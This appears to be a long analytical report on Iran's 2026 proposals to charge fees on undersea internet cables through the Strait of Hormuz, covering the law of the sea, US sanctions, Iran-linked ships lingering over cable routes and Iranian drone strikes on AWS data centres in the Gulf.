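The call for Iranian companies to control cable repairs was part of a wider plan to make money from the cables. On 9 May 2026 two news agencies linked to the IRGC, Tasnim and Fars, published proposals for such a plan, according to the risk analysis firm RANE. Tasnim set out three steps, which Iran International's *IRGC-linked media calls for fees on Hormuz undersea internet cables* (2026) summarises. Iran would:

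- charge foreign companies for an initial licence and for renewing it each year
- require technology companies such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft to operate under Iranian law
- give Iranian companies exclusive control of maintenance and repair

Fars made much the same case in a thread on X. *Iran eyes fees on Hormuz internet cables as new lever* (Kamiar, 2026) reports that the two agencies also suggested Iran could monitor the data in the cables.

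At about the same time, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a spokesman for Iran's military, wrote on X, "We will impose fees on internet cables." Salem and Tamimi reported that lawmakers in Tehran discussed a plan that could cover cables linking Arab countries to Europe and Asia. On 18 May, the IRGC wrote more tentatively that Iran "could declare" all fibre-optic cables through the strait subject to permits, according to LBCI's *Iran Guards threaten to impose permits on internet cables passing through Hormuz* (2026).

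Arab News said it was unclear whether Iran meant to charge the companies that lay cables, those that own or operate them, or those that use them. The difference matters because a cable's owner needs permission to use the seabed, while a company that only buys capacity does not.

### The $15 billion estimate

Mostafa Taheri, a member of the Iranian parliament's Industries Commission, said transit fees could bring in up to $15 billion. Kamiar's report of the estimate gives neither a method nor a period. If Taheri meant $15 billion a year from the five cables that are probably in service, each would have to pay:

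15 ÷ 5 = $3 billion a year

That is six times the cost of building the Fibre in Gulf system. Even if the sum covered ten years, each cable would owe $300 million a year. Egypt hosts many of the cables between Europe and Asia, and it earns only hundreds of millions of dollars a year from all of them, according to Salem and Tamimi. A bill on Taheri's scale would give owners a strong reason to move traffic to land routes.

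Tasnim's claim that the strait's cables carry more than $10 trillion in financial transactions a day also looks wrong, because that figure usually refers to all the world's subsea cables together.

### What became of the plan

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a law, decree or price list for cables, or of an owner paying a fee. Iran did set up a system for ships, which it could in principle extend to cables.

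The Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, announced the Persian Gulf Strait Authority on 18 May, the same day as the IRGC's statement on permits, according to The Express Tribune's *Tehran moves to tighten Hormuz chokehold*. The authority seems to have begun work before then. Argus Media's *Over 300 vessels engaged with Strait Authority* (2026) reported that more than 300 foreign vessels had contacted the authority for permits since late April.

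Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates formally rejected the authority and told merchant ships not to deal with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gulf States Tell Ships Not to Use Iran's Strait of Hormuz Route* (2026). The authority has no publicly known role in licensing cables.

Parliament has been working on a bill for the strait since 13 July, and a committee approved its general outlines in August, according to 杨 (2026), in *Iranian parliamentary committee approves Hormuz Strait security action plan*. The published summaries are about ships and cargo:

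- **Bans.** American and Israeli ships, and those of other hostile states, could not pass. Countries and people that had harmed Iran would get no permit until they paid compensation, according to Sputnik Iran's *جزئیات طرح راهبردی مدیریت تنگه هرمز در مجلس ایران* (2026).
- **Fees.** Iran could charge ships for services such as navigation, insurance and environmental protection, and collect the money in rials or another currency of its choice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iranian MPs advance plan to charge Hormuz ships*.
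- **Penalties.** Iran could temporarily detain a ship that broke the rules and take 20 per cent of its cargo or the cargo's value. The committee finished its review on 27 September, after approving an article that would make the law the only legal regime for the strait, according to Vetogate's *إيران تعلن الانتهاء من مشروع قانون بشأن مضيق هرمز* (2026).

Iran Daily's undated article *Parliamentary panel approves bill to tighten control over Hormuz* describes a 12-article bill with fees for security and environmental services. It does not mention cables either. A proposal on shipping lanes, which may be part of one of these bills, still had no date in the full parliament in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Hormuz Shipping-Lane Proposal Awaits a Parliamentary Vote*.

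A cable fee may not need a vote in parliament. In June a member of the Industries Commission said that the Supreme National Security Council decides on service fees in the strait, according to Ebtekar's *تصمیمات در خصوص تنگه هرمز تحت مدیریت شورای عالی امنیت ملی است*. The council could presumably extend those fees to cables by decree, but it has announced no such decree. By October the public threats were about attacking cables if the war resumed, according to The Straits Times.

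The demand may have been useful to Iran even if nobody ever paid. In an article carried with Iran International's *Hormuz traffic rises despite US blockade* (2026), Tom Sharpe, a former Royal Navy officer, described it as a way to create uncertainty and watch how markets, companies and insurers reacted. That would explain why officials gave so little detail, but it is also possible that nobody had worked out the plan.

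### The case for Iran's claim

Iran's legal argument rests mainly on the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). It is stronger than most commentary suggests, at least for cables in Iran's own waters.

Under Article 2, a coastal state's sovereignty covers the bed and subsoil of its territorial sea as well as the water. Article 79 preserves the state's right to set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea. It does not list the permitted conditions or rule out a fee. Other countries also charge, including Britain, where the Crown Estate manages most of the seabed out to 12 nautical miles and charges cable owners for using it.

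Fars was right that transit passage, which ships have through international straits such as Hormuz, does not remove Iran's authority over cables. Transit passage is the usual reply to Iran's demand, but Article 38 defines it as freedom of navigation and overflight, which does not cover a cable lying on the seabed. Article 34 adds that the rules on passage do not otherwise affect the bordering states' sovereignty over the bed and subsoil. Kamiar's statement that the principle also protects the flow of communications goes further than the text.

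Eric Lavault, a former French naval officer, told Arab News that Iran normally has no right to demand tolls from passing ships, "and the same goes for cables". He is right about ships, because Article 26 of UNCLOS allows charges on foreign ships only for specific services, not for passage alone. UNCLOS has no matching rule for cables in the territorial sea.

### Where the claim stops

The IRGC based its claim to "all" cables in the strait on sovereignty over Iran's territorial sea, which covers only the Iranian side. Iran and Oman agreed a seabed boundary through the strait in 1974. Most of the cables run through Omani waters, where only Oman can set conditions. FALCON and GBI are the main exceptions.

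The law favours the cable owners beyond the territorial sea. Article 79 entitles all states to lay cables on the continental shelf, the seabed beyond the territorial sea where a coastal state has rights to resources. The coastal state may take reasonable measures to explore the shelf and exploit its oil and gas, but otherwise may not impede the laying or maintenance of cables. It can insist on approving the route of a pipeline but not of a cable. A compulsory transit fee or a rule that only Iranian ships could make repairs would almost certainly count as an impediment.

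| Where the cable lies | Who can set conditions | Could Iran charge for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's territorial sea, new cable | Iran | Yes |
| Iran's territorial sea, existing cable | Iran, within the terms already agreed | Only if those terms allow it |
| Iran's continental shelf | Iran, for limited purposes such as protecting oil and gas work | No, under the usual reading |
| Omani or other Arab territorial sea | The state concerned | No |

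Iran signed UNCLOS in 1982 but never ratified it, so it is not bound by the convention as a treaty. The United States never signed it, although Arab News writes that the two countries are in the same position. Many UNCLOS rules still bind states that never joined, because they are also customary law, meaning rules that states generally follow and accept as binding.

Staying outside the treaty does little to weaken Iran's claim over its territorial seabed, because customary law also gives coastal states sovereignty there. It helps Iran mainly on the continental shelf. When Iran signed an earlier convention on the shelf in 1958, it reserved the right to refuse cables there, and its 1993 law on maritime areas claims the power to regulate cable laying beyond the territorial sea. A state that consistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming can sometimes claim an exemption from it.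 Iran has an unusually long record of objecting, but other states would probably reject its claim, and an exemption would still not apply in Omani waters.

#### Existing cables, repairs and company law

Irini Papanicolopulu, a professor of international law at SOAS University of London, told CNN that Iran has to keep to the contracts made when existing cables were laid. She said any state can decide whether to allow new cables in its territorial sea, and on what terms.

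FALCON and GBI presumably have such agreements for their Iranian landings, but the terms are not public. Iran might be able to raise its charges when a licence is renewed. It could not lawfully add a fee during a contract that fixed the price, although an owner might struggle to enforce the contract against the Iranian government.

The contract matters because UNCLOS gives existing cables little protection in an ordinary territorial sea. Article 51 requires island states such as Indonesia to respect foreign cables that already cross the waters between their islands and to allow repairs, but Iran has no equivalent duty.

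Iran's demand that Iranian ships do the repairs has precedents, as several countries already reserve coastal work for national vessels. Iran could probably impose such a rule in its territorial sea, unless a contract provided otherwise.

The demand that Meta, Google and others operate under Iranian law is the weakest of the three. Iran can attach conditions to a cable in its waters and regulate a landing station on its soil. Neither power lets it govern a foreign company's business elsewhere just because the company's data crosses the strait.

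#### The 1884 cable convention

The 1884 Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables hardly affects the dispute over fees, because it does not deal with transit charges and applies only outside territorial waters. It is more relevant to sabotage, since it requires its members to punish people who break cables deliberately or through negligence. Its protection against sabotage would be limited during this war, however, because Article 15 leaves countries at war free to act as they would without it.

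### The comparison with Egypt

Iranian media point to Egypt as a precedent for charging fees. An international law expert cited by Salem and Tamimi replied that Suez is a canal dug through Egyptian territory, while Hormuz is a natural strait governed by different rules.

That reply works well for ships, because a state that builds and maintains a canal can charge for its use, but a state beside a natural strait can't charge ships simply for passing. It works less well for cables, which the right of passage through a natural strait does not cover. If a new cable crossed Iran's territorial sea, Iran could charge for it much as Egypt does.

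A stronger objection is that most of the cables through Hormuz never enter Iranian territory, whereas 2Africa and many others come ashore in Egypt and cross it by land. In return for payment, Egypt also provides their owners with landing stations and protected routes between two seas. Iran was offering permission to use a seabed that mostly belongs to Oman, along with repairs that E-Marine already provides.

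Egypt can charge only so much because cable owners can look for a route around the country, as Google did with Blue-Raman. Most operators already avoided Iranian waters, and a new fee would give them another reason to stay away.

### Why American companies could not pay

Even if Iran could lawfully charge a fee, an American company could not legally pay it without a licence from the Treasury, because US sanctions ban Americans from almost all dealings with the Iranian government. The United States also lists the IRGC as a foreign terrorist organisation, so knowingly giving it money can be a serious crime. Paying in rials would not change this. The Treasury allows some internet services for ordinary Iranians, but that is very different from paying the state to let a cable pass.

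Salem and Tamimi suggest that the technology companies may therefore see Iran's demand as posturing. Foreign cable owners have more freedom, but they would risk secondary sanctions, which the United States imposes on non-American companies that deal with the targets of its sanctions. A telecoms company that lost access to American banks and customers would probably lose far more than one cable is worth.

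Max Meizlish of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that favours strict sanctions, told Iran International that some ships had paid Iran to pass through the strait despite sanctions. He warned that other companies might come to treat payment as a normal cost if the United States did not enforce its rules.

Cable owners are less likely than shipowners to take that risk. A little-known company can own a single tanker and avoid doing business with Americans, but cable owners are mostly large telecoms groups, and many sell capacity to the American companies that Iran wants to regulate. If a consortium has an American member, US rules also bar that member from approving or assisting a foreign partner's payment.

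If a cable failed in Iran's territorial sea, Iran could make a repair permit conditional on a fee that the owner was not allowed to pay. The owner would then have to get a licence from the US Treasury or leave the cable broken.

### What Iran could ask of Pearls

The exact route of Pearls is not public, so outsiders can't be certain whose waters it crosses. None of its planned landings is in Iran, so its owners had good reason to follow the older cables through Omani waters. If they did, Iran has no legal right to charge a fee for the cable's passage through Hormuz.

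Two places further inside the Gulf are less clear:

- **Abu Musa and the Tunbs.** Iran has held these three islands, just inside the strait, since 1971, but the Emirates also claim them. Whether Iran could set conditions for a cable within 12 nautical miles of them depends on who owns them. There is room to pass further south, near the Emirati coast.
- **Al-Faw.** The Iraqi landing is close to the Iranian border, and the two countries have not agreed where their territorial seas meet. A branch there might enter waters that Iran considers its own.

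Elsewhere, some of the cable's main line may lie on Iran's side of the continental shelf. Iran could then ask the owners to keep clear of its oil and gas work, but under the usual reading of the law it could not charge them fees or refuse to allow repairs.

Most of the known remaining work is at the Arab landings, where the Arab states control permits. Sanctions would probably block a payment to Iran in any case, because Meta is an investor.

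Iran's rules for ships could be a bigger obstacle than a cable fee. The bill in parliament would let Iran require a permit for a replacement installation ship and charge it for services. If the ship broke the rules, Iran could seize part of its cargo, which could include the cable itself. ASN's ships might get through, since Iran let a French-registered container ship use its approved route in June. E-Marine's ships could have more trouble if Iran decided to treat the Emirates as a hostile state.

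## Ships lingering over cables in October 2026

On 6 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that at least four ships linked to Iran had been lingering over subsea cable routes in the Gulf of Oman, just outside the Strait of Hormuz. Windward, an Israeli company, tracked the ships. Three were tankers under US sanctions and the fourth was a small Iranian fishing boat, according to Ynet's summary of the article. All four switched off their AIS transponders at some point in October.

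One of the tankers, the Celestial Sea, circled the 2Africa route for just over four hours on 14 October. The next day, it stopped transmitting while it was between that route and the Bay of Bengal Gateway, a cable that connects the Emirates and Oman with India, Sri Lanka and Malaysia. The Persian-language site Gooya News reports that the ship was silent for 86 hours, or about three and a half days. Ynet writes that the ship changed direction over the cable route four days later and then anchored off Shinas in northern Oman. If both accounts are right, it turned at about the time its signal came back.

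| Ship | Reported movements | Cables nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Celestial Sea | Circled for four hours on 14 October, then sent no AIS signal for 86 hours | 2Africa, Bay of Bengal Gateway |
| Tanker run by the National Iranian Tanker Company | Moved very slowly for about ten days | Several |
| Third tanker | Slowed over cable routes; few details | Not specified |
| Fishing boat | Stayed in the area from 21 to 26 October | Europe India Gateway, Transworld |

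### Iran's threats that month

The movements came during a series of public threats. On 11 October, Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) quoted Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, as saying that Iran could strike "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if heavy fighting resumed.

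Hossein Mohebbi, a spokesman for the IRGC, brought up the cables again on 19 October, but accounts of the speech differ. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack undersea cables in the Strait of Hormuz*, citing The Telegraph, reports that he called them "legitimate new targets". EconoTimes' *Iran's Revolutionary Guard Cites Hormuz Cables, Pledges New Targets* (2026), citing the Turkish agency Anadolu, reports that he promised new targets and mentioned the cables, but did not identify them as targets.

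Two days later another IRGC general, Yadollah Javani, explicitly warned that Iran could target cables in the strait if its own infrastructure came under attack, according to *Undersea Internet cables could be targeted in retaliation for attacks on Iran* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran plans attacks on Gulf undersea internet cables*, one of the two unnamed officials who described Iran's attack plans to Reuters on 23 October said that a new attack on Iran would leave "no more red lines". The official also said that Iran had full access to the cables and could easily destroy them. Rezaei was still making threats at the end of November, this time about data centres. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he told CNN, according to Cook (2026) in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*.

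Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, told Reuters that Iran wanted Gulf governments and company executives to worry about their investments and put pressure on Trump. Ships loitering over cables could serve the same purpose even if nobody planned to damage the cables. But a crew that wanted to be noticed would have little reason to switch off AIS.

The timing suggests a link between the ships' movements and officials' threats, but it doesn't prove much. The Celestial Sea circled 2Africa three days after the report of Rezaei's threat, and the fishing boat arrived on the day of Javani's threat. However, officials were making threats so often that almost any ship movement in the second half of October would have followed one within days.

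The ships' location also doesn't quite match the threats. Mohebbi and Javani spoke of cables under the Strait of Hormuz, but the ships were outside it. Of the cables named in the press accounts, only FALCON carries traffic through the strait, and the tankers passed it too. The 2Africa route is part of Pearls, which was still unfinished inside the Gulf, so cutting it would have disconnected few users, if any.

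### What AIS and satellite images can show

A ship under way usually sends an AIS signal every few seconds with its course, speed and position, which comes from its satellite navigation receiver. Satellites and shore stations pick up the signals, and analysts join the positions into a track and lay it over a map of cables.

The track shows where a ship reported being and how fast it was moving, but not what the crew was doing. A gap in the track may mean that the crew switched off the transmitter, someone jammed the signal, or a satellite missed it among the signals of other ships.

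Satellite images can fill some of the gaps. Optical images need daylight and a clear sky, but can show what type of ship is there. Radar satellites send out their own radio pulses, so they work at night and through cloud, though a ship may appear as little more than a bright shape with a measurable length. Analysts compare each ship in an image with the AIS signals from the same place and time. If a ship has no matching signal, they try to identify it from its size, shape and last known course.

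In one example from Windward's *The Q2 2026 Undersea Cables Risk Report*, an optical satellite photographed the Saga, a sanctioned Russian tanker, above cables near Crete at 09:21 on 11 May. A radar satellite detected it in the same position at 16:30. The two images are good evidence that the ship was there, whatever its AIS signal indicated.

But the two passes were more than seven hours apart, which is longer than the Celestial Sea spent circling 2Africa. A ship could circle a cable for that long between two such passes and appear in neither image. Ynet reports that Windward tracked the three tankers with satellite images as well as positioning data, but does not say when the images were taken, so they may not cover the four hours of circling or the 86 hours of silence.

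Neither method shows the seabed. According to Windward's report, in AIS data "an anchor drop and an anchor drag are the same event", although only a drag is likely to pull a cable along. The ships' distance from the cables is also somewhat uncertain, because the cables' owners keep the exact routes confidential.

### Other reasons to slow down or go dark

Windward told the Financial Times that the behaviour "fits the profile of mapping the cable routes", or of placing explosives while AIS was off. Maritime experts cited in the same article said there could be other explanations, according to Gooya News.

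Two of the tankers were empty and may have been waiting for cargo, as many other ships in the Gulf of Oman were. Windward estimated that tankers off Khor Fakkan, Fujairah and Sohar were transferring about 3.97 million barrels of crude a day from ship to ship between 12 and 14 October, according to MarineLink's *Top Five Maritime Threats Across the Gulf* (2026). The Celestial Sea anchored at Shinas, on the same stretch of coast.

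Windward replies that commercial ships waiting nearby for oil behaved differently, according to The Jerusalem Post. The four ships "sailed normally until they reached a specific cable corridor", it said, and only then slowed, turned or went dark. This is a reasonable argument against ordinary waiting, but it is less convincing for sanctioned tankers, which may avoid busy anchorages and try to hide their meetings with other ships. A better comparison would be with other sanctioned tankers, including some in waters without cables, but Windward does not seem to have published one.

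**Evading sanctions and the blockade.** Iranian tankers often switch off AIS to hide oil sales. In mid-October 2025, a year before these events, only nine of the National Iranian Tanker Company's 88 tankers were still transmitting, according to Windward figures in Maritimes Crimes' *Middle East & Asia* (2025). The rest were silent:

(88 − 9) ÷ 88 ≈ 90 per cent

If most of the fleet can go dark at once for commercial reasons, a gap in one tanker's signal says little about cables.

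The US blockade gave tankers another reason to slow down or turn back. On 18 October a sanctioned Russian tanker entered the Gulf of Oman, slowed from nine knots to about one, loitered and turned back the next day. Windward interpreted this as an apparent test of a US Navy restriction line, not as interest in cables. The movement sounds similar to those in the Financial Times report. The cables, anchorages and navy patrols were all in the same small sea, so a ship that changed course near a cable may have been reacting to something else.

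A crew may also switch off AIS to avoid attack, because it makes the ship easier to find. On 18 October, two projectiles hit a tug off Khor Fakkan, which Windward counted as the 27th attack on shipping that month. JMIC (2026) had already advised in March that ships could be expected to pass through the strait without AIS. The IRGC's navy warned in October that it would treat such ships as hostile, but that warning covered the strait itself, and ships linked to Iran presumably had less to fear from it.

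Jamming can block AIS, and false satellite navigation signals can make a ship appear in the wrong place on the map. The marine insurance firm Astaara noted more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation on 12 March in an area that included the Gulf of Oman. A week earlier, Windward had found 44 zones of false AIS signals and 92 of blocked AIS in the Persian Gulf, according to Maritime Professional's *Windward Daily Brief March 5*. In other parts of the world, including Shanghai in 2019, false signals have made ships appear to sail in circles.

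Interference may have caused the four-hour loop, unless a satellite image confirms that the ship made the loop. It is a weaker explanation for the 86-hour gap. Windward tracked other ships waiting nearby, so AIS was probably working in at least part of the area.

The fishing boat may simply have been fishing. Gooya News calls it a fishing support vessel, in which case it may have been waiting for the boats it served.

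### How common lingering is

Ships often linger near cables. Windward's *Undersea Cables Risk Report H1 2026* counts more than 2,700 events worldwide in which a ship stayed near a cable route for over 24 hours. The report's title refers to half a year, but Windward's *Why Russian-Linked Vessels Are Loitering Above European Subsea Cables* gives the period as the first quarter of 2026, which works out to about 30 events a day.

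The Celestial Sea's four hours over 2Africa would have been too short for that count. A closer match is Windward's broader count of slow movements lasting more than one hour. It recorded 34,081 of these in the second quarter, 2.4 per cent fewer than in the first. The first-quarter total was therefore about 34,900, and only a small share of those events lasted more than a day:

34,081 ÷ 0.976 ≈ 34,900

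2,700 ÷ 34,900 ≈ 8 per cent

So it is not unusual for a ship to spend four hours near a cable. But both counts seem to leave out tankers. Going by the regional percentages in the second-quarter report, about 9,400 events involved service vessels, such as tugs and survey ships, and 24,700 involved fishing vessels, which together make up the total.

Service and fishing vessels often have to move slowly to do their work, but a tanker on a normal voyage does not, so circling for four hours is probably more unusual for a tanker. Windward's figures are not enough to tell how much more unusual. That would require a count of the tankers that loop or drift in the Gulf of Oman in a typical month of the war.

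The fishing boat is easier to compare because it stayed for about five days. Windward recorded 264 events involving Iranian fishing vessels in the Indian Ocean in the second quarter, or about three a day. Its first-quarter figures are less reliable. The earlier report gives 1,790 Iranian events in that ocean, but the later one gives a worldwide total of 8,042 for all fishing and service vessels from "states of concern". Subtracting 7,560 Chinese fishing events and 155 service-vessel events leaves far too few:

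8,042 − 7,560 − 155 = 327

Windward may have changed its method between the two reports, but it does not explain the difference.

### Windward's interpretation

Windward sells cable monitoring to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in finding threats. Its first report ends with the line "Protect Your Cables. See Windward in Action." The company is also based mostly in Israel, which is at war with Iran. Neither fact makes its ship tracks wrong, and other companies with AIS data could check them. Windward's interpretation of the tracks deserves more caution, especially as it had already misread ASN's force majeure notices in May.

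Its treatment of Iranian service vessels is another reason for caution. Their slow movements near cables fell from 62 in the first quarter to 17 in the second, while the average length rose from 11.1 to 23.3 hours. Windward concluded that Iran might be shifting to fewer but more valuable operations. But one tug that sat still off Oman for 142.7 hours accounts for much of the increase. Without it, the average would be:

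(17 × 23.3 − 142.7) ÷ 16 ≈ 15.8 hours

The tug stopped on 19 April, six days after the US blockade of Iranian ports began, so it may just have been unable to go home.

Windward acknowledges some of these limits in its article on Russian-linked ships in Europe. It writes that weather, mechanical trouble or signal loss could explain any single case, but argues that the pattern across many ships is harder to dismiss. That argument works only if the cases are a fair sample. Analysts who search for odd movements near cables will find some, and they may never count similar movements elsewhere.

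Europe's experience also suggests caution about assuming sabotage. Ships have damaged at least 11 cables in the Baltic Sea since October 2023, and many people suspected Russian sabotage. By late June 2026, officials from several North Sea and Baltic governments were increasingly confident that most of the recent breaks were accidents, according to Windward's second-quarter report.

The October ship tracks are a good reason to inspect the cables, particularly given Iran's threats, but they are weak evidence that anyone had mapped the cables or placed explosives on them.

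### Responses and inspections

Glory International FZ, which owns the Celestial Sea, did not respond to the Financial Times. Two weeks earlier, the US State Department and Iran's foreign ministry had not answered Reuters' questions about the alleged attack plans, and the Gulf states had not immediately commented.

Gooya News wrote on 6 November that nobody had presented evidence of sabotage by the four ships. Neither its article nor The Jerusalem Post's, published two days later, mentions an inspection or any damage to a cable. It is unclear whether a government or cable owner investigated later in the month.

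The owner of a live cable would notice a break almost immediately, but tests from a landing station would not reveal an object lying beside an undamaged cable. Someone would have to send a ship or an underwater vehicle to look. That should be easier in the Gulf of Oman than inside the Persian Gulf, because the ship would not have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

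## The strikes on data centres and the Gulf's AI plans

The October ship movements caused no known damage, but Iran had already hit the Gulf's digital infrastructure on land. In March 2026 its drones damaged three of the data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

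AWS rents out computers and storage from groups of data centres called regions. Each region has several availability zones, separate sites meant to back one another up. The regions in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain had three zones each. A customer that spread its systems across a region's zones could expect those systems to keep running if one zone had a fire or power cut.

### What failed and for how long

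The first strike came at about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March. Amazon's notices give the time as 4:30 am because they use US Pacific time (webhosting.today, 2026). Amazon at first wrote only that "objects" had struck the building and started a fire, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. Firefighters then cut the power, including the backup generators. By the next day a second Emirati zone was also failing.

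Amazon's first notice about Bahrain came shortly before 9 am local time on 2 March, according to the copies in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Inverarity's *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (2026) dates all three strikes to 1 March, which is probably a day too early for the Bahrain strike.

During 2 March, Amazon lengthened its recovery forecast for Bahrain from "many hours" to at least a day. Early on 3 March it confirmed that drones had directly struck two sites in the Emirates and that another drone had exploded close to a site in Bahrain. The strikes had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires had caused further damage. Amazon now expected a "prolonged" recovery and advised customers to move their workloads out of the Middle East.

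The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 AWS services failed or ran badly, including EC2 (rented computers), S3 (file storage) and DynamoDB (a database). Many other AWS services are built on S3 and DynamoDB, so the problems spread even to the undamaged Emirati zone. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports outages at three large Emirati banks and at Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app. Some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not legally move their data abroad, so they had to wait.

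Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, but that can't be right, because Amazon wrote on 30 April that repairs in Bahrain and the Emirates would take several months. It also stopped billing customers there. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) counted 31 disrupted services in the two countries that week, while Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) counted 37 in the Emirates alone. Amazon may have changed its status page between the two counts.

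On 15 September Amazon abandoned part of the recovery because it could not restore anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Amazon wrote that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. Amazon has not disclosed how much data its customers lost. Most of them had been able to restart elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy.

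The money matters less to Amazon than the lost sites do. DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026) puts the credits to customers at roughly $150 million and adds that insurance policies normally exclude war. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, so the credits were a small part of one quarter's revenue:

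0.15 ÷ 42.2 ≈ 0.4 per cent

### Later attacks in Bahrain

In early March Amazon reported damage at one site in Bahrain, but by September it was describing damage across several zones. Either later attacks caused the rest or Amazon found more damage than it had first reported. Three later incidents are possible causes, though the evidence for them is uneven:

- **Late March.** Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, according to a Reuters report cited in w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). Amazon's public status page showed no new event.
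- **Early April.** The IRGC named 18 technology companies as targets, and a strike in Bahrain followed within about a day. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* places it at a Hamala site where the telecoms operator Batelco hosts AWS equipment.
- **July.** The IRGC claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's main infrastructure in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's status page did not confirm it.

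MEA Tech Watch overstates the evidence when it calls the April strike confirmed. The report of damage to Amazon comes from one unnamed person who spoke to the Financial Times, according to *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. MEA Tech Watch's description of the damage also closely resembles Amazon's notice of 3 March, so the outlet may be describing the earlier strike.

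### No known hit on a cable or landing station

In its public notices from March, Amazon attributed the failures to damaged buildings, lost power and water, and did not mention a damaged cable or landing station. It also told customers to copy their data to Europe, Asia or the United States, which would have made little sense if the international links had failed too. In late April Reuters reported that the subsea cables had been spared.

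The April strike comes closest to an exception, because Batelco is a telecoms operator and owns cable landings. But the reports describe Hamala as a headquarters with cloud equipment, and none identifies a landing station there. A brief outage at a landing station could have gone unreported if the operator had other routes, but a destroyed station would be much harder to hide.

### Buildings, cables and landing stations

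A data centre is large, fixed and easy for a drone to reach, and its users notice within minutes if it goes down. A buried cable is much harder to attack, and operators can often reroute its traffic, but repairs may have to wait for a ship.

Drones can reach a cable landing station, as the consultant Mike Constable pointed out to Scientific American. If several cables end at the same station, one strike could disconnect all of them from the country where they land.

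| | Data centre | Landing station | Cable at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of finding it | Easy | Fairly easy | Nautical charts show the route, but the cable is usually buried |
| Likely threat | Drone or missile | Drone or missile | Anchor, or deliberate cutting |
| First effect | Services stop | Cables ending there lose that country | Traffic moves, if other routes have room |
| Stored data | May be lost for good | Safe | Safe |
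| Repair | New building work and equipment | New equipment, but no ship | A ship, permits and safe water |

Constable is probably right that such sites are more vulnerable than cables at sea, but a strike on one would not necessarily cause the longest outage, because the repair would not need a ship. Technicians would still need spare equipment and a safe place to work. In Bahrain, Amazon had to coordinate with local authorities and check that the site was safe for its staff before repairing the power and cooling.

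The AWS case also complicates the idea that cables are the slow thing to repair. In peacetime a cable repair takes about one to three weeks. More than six months after the strikes, Amazon was still replacing its damaged infrastructure, and some of the data was gone. The cables were what allowed other customers to get their data out. Copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a single 100 Gbit/s channel takes most of a day:

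8 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

If Iran had hit the cable landing stations first, many customers without backups abroad might have had no practical way to save their data. Attacks on landing stations and data centres would therefore do more harm together than separately. Iran's October threats named both cables and data centres.

The strikes make the Emirates' reliance on Fujairah look riskier. Landing there keeps most of the country's cables clear of the strait, but it also puts many connections on one short stretch of coast. It isn't clear how many of the cables share a building.

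### What an AI data centre needs from a cable

The Gulf states want to sell computing capacity to other countries as well as use it themselves, and Steptoe describes such exports as the ultimate goal of both Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. According to Capacity, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were betting that the two countries would handle AI work for South Asia and Africa. Some kinds of this work depend more on subsea cables than others.

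Training is the process of building a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Thousands of chips exchange results constantly, but mostly within one site. The training data has to arrive from outside and the finished model may have to leave, and neither transfer is urgent. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes. Sending it over one 100 Gbit/s channel takes less than three minutes:

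2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹¹ = 160 seconds

A data centre could keep training an AI model through a cable outage if it already had the training data, although engineers abroad might lose control of the run.

Serving users abroad is different because every question and answer has to cross the border while the user waits. The amount of data may still be modest. A million people reading text answers at once, at 10 kbit/s each, would use 10 Gbit/s, a tenth of the same channel. If the same million people watched video at 5 Mbit/s each, they would need 5 Tbit/s, about a quarter of the 21 Tbit/s that Steptoe gives as the design capacity of one 2Africa fibre pair.

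A text service therefore needs a reliable connection more than a high-capacity one. A detour that adds a tenth of a second hardly matters when the model takes several seconds to answer. But a complete break cuts off every foreign customer at once, and those customers can usually switch to a data centre in another country.

Both countries have cable landings outside the Strait of Hormuz, so Steptoe's claim that reliable exports depend completely on the Gulf's subsea cables is too strong if it refers to the cables through the strait. Existing data centres also evidently operate without three of the five cable systems that Al Majalla calls essential to Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, and to the Gulf sites of AWS and Google. Those three (Pearls, Fibre in Gulf and the Gulf branch of Sea-Me-We 6) are not yet in service inside the Gulf. They would matter more as exports grew,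 or if another cable failed.

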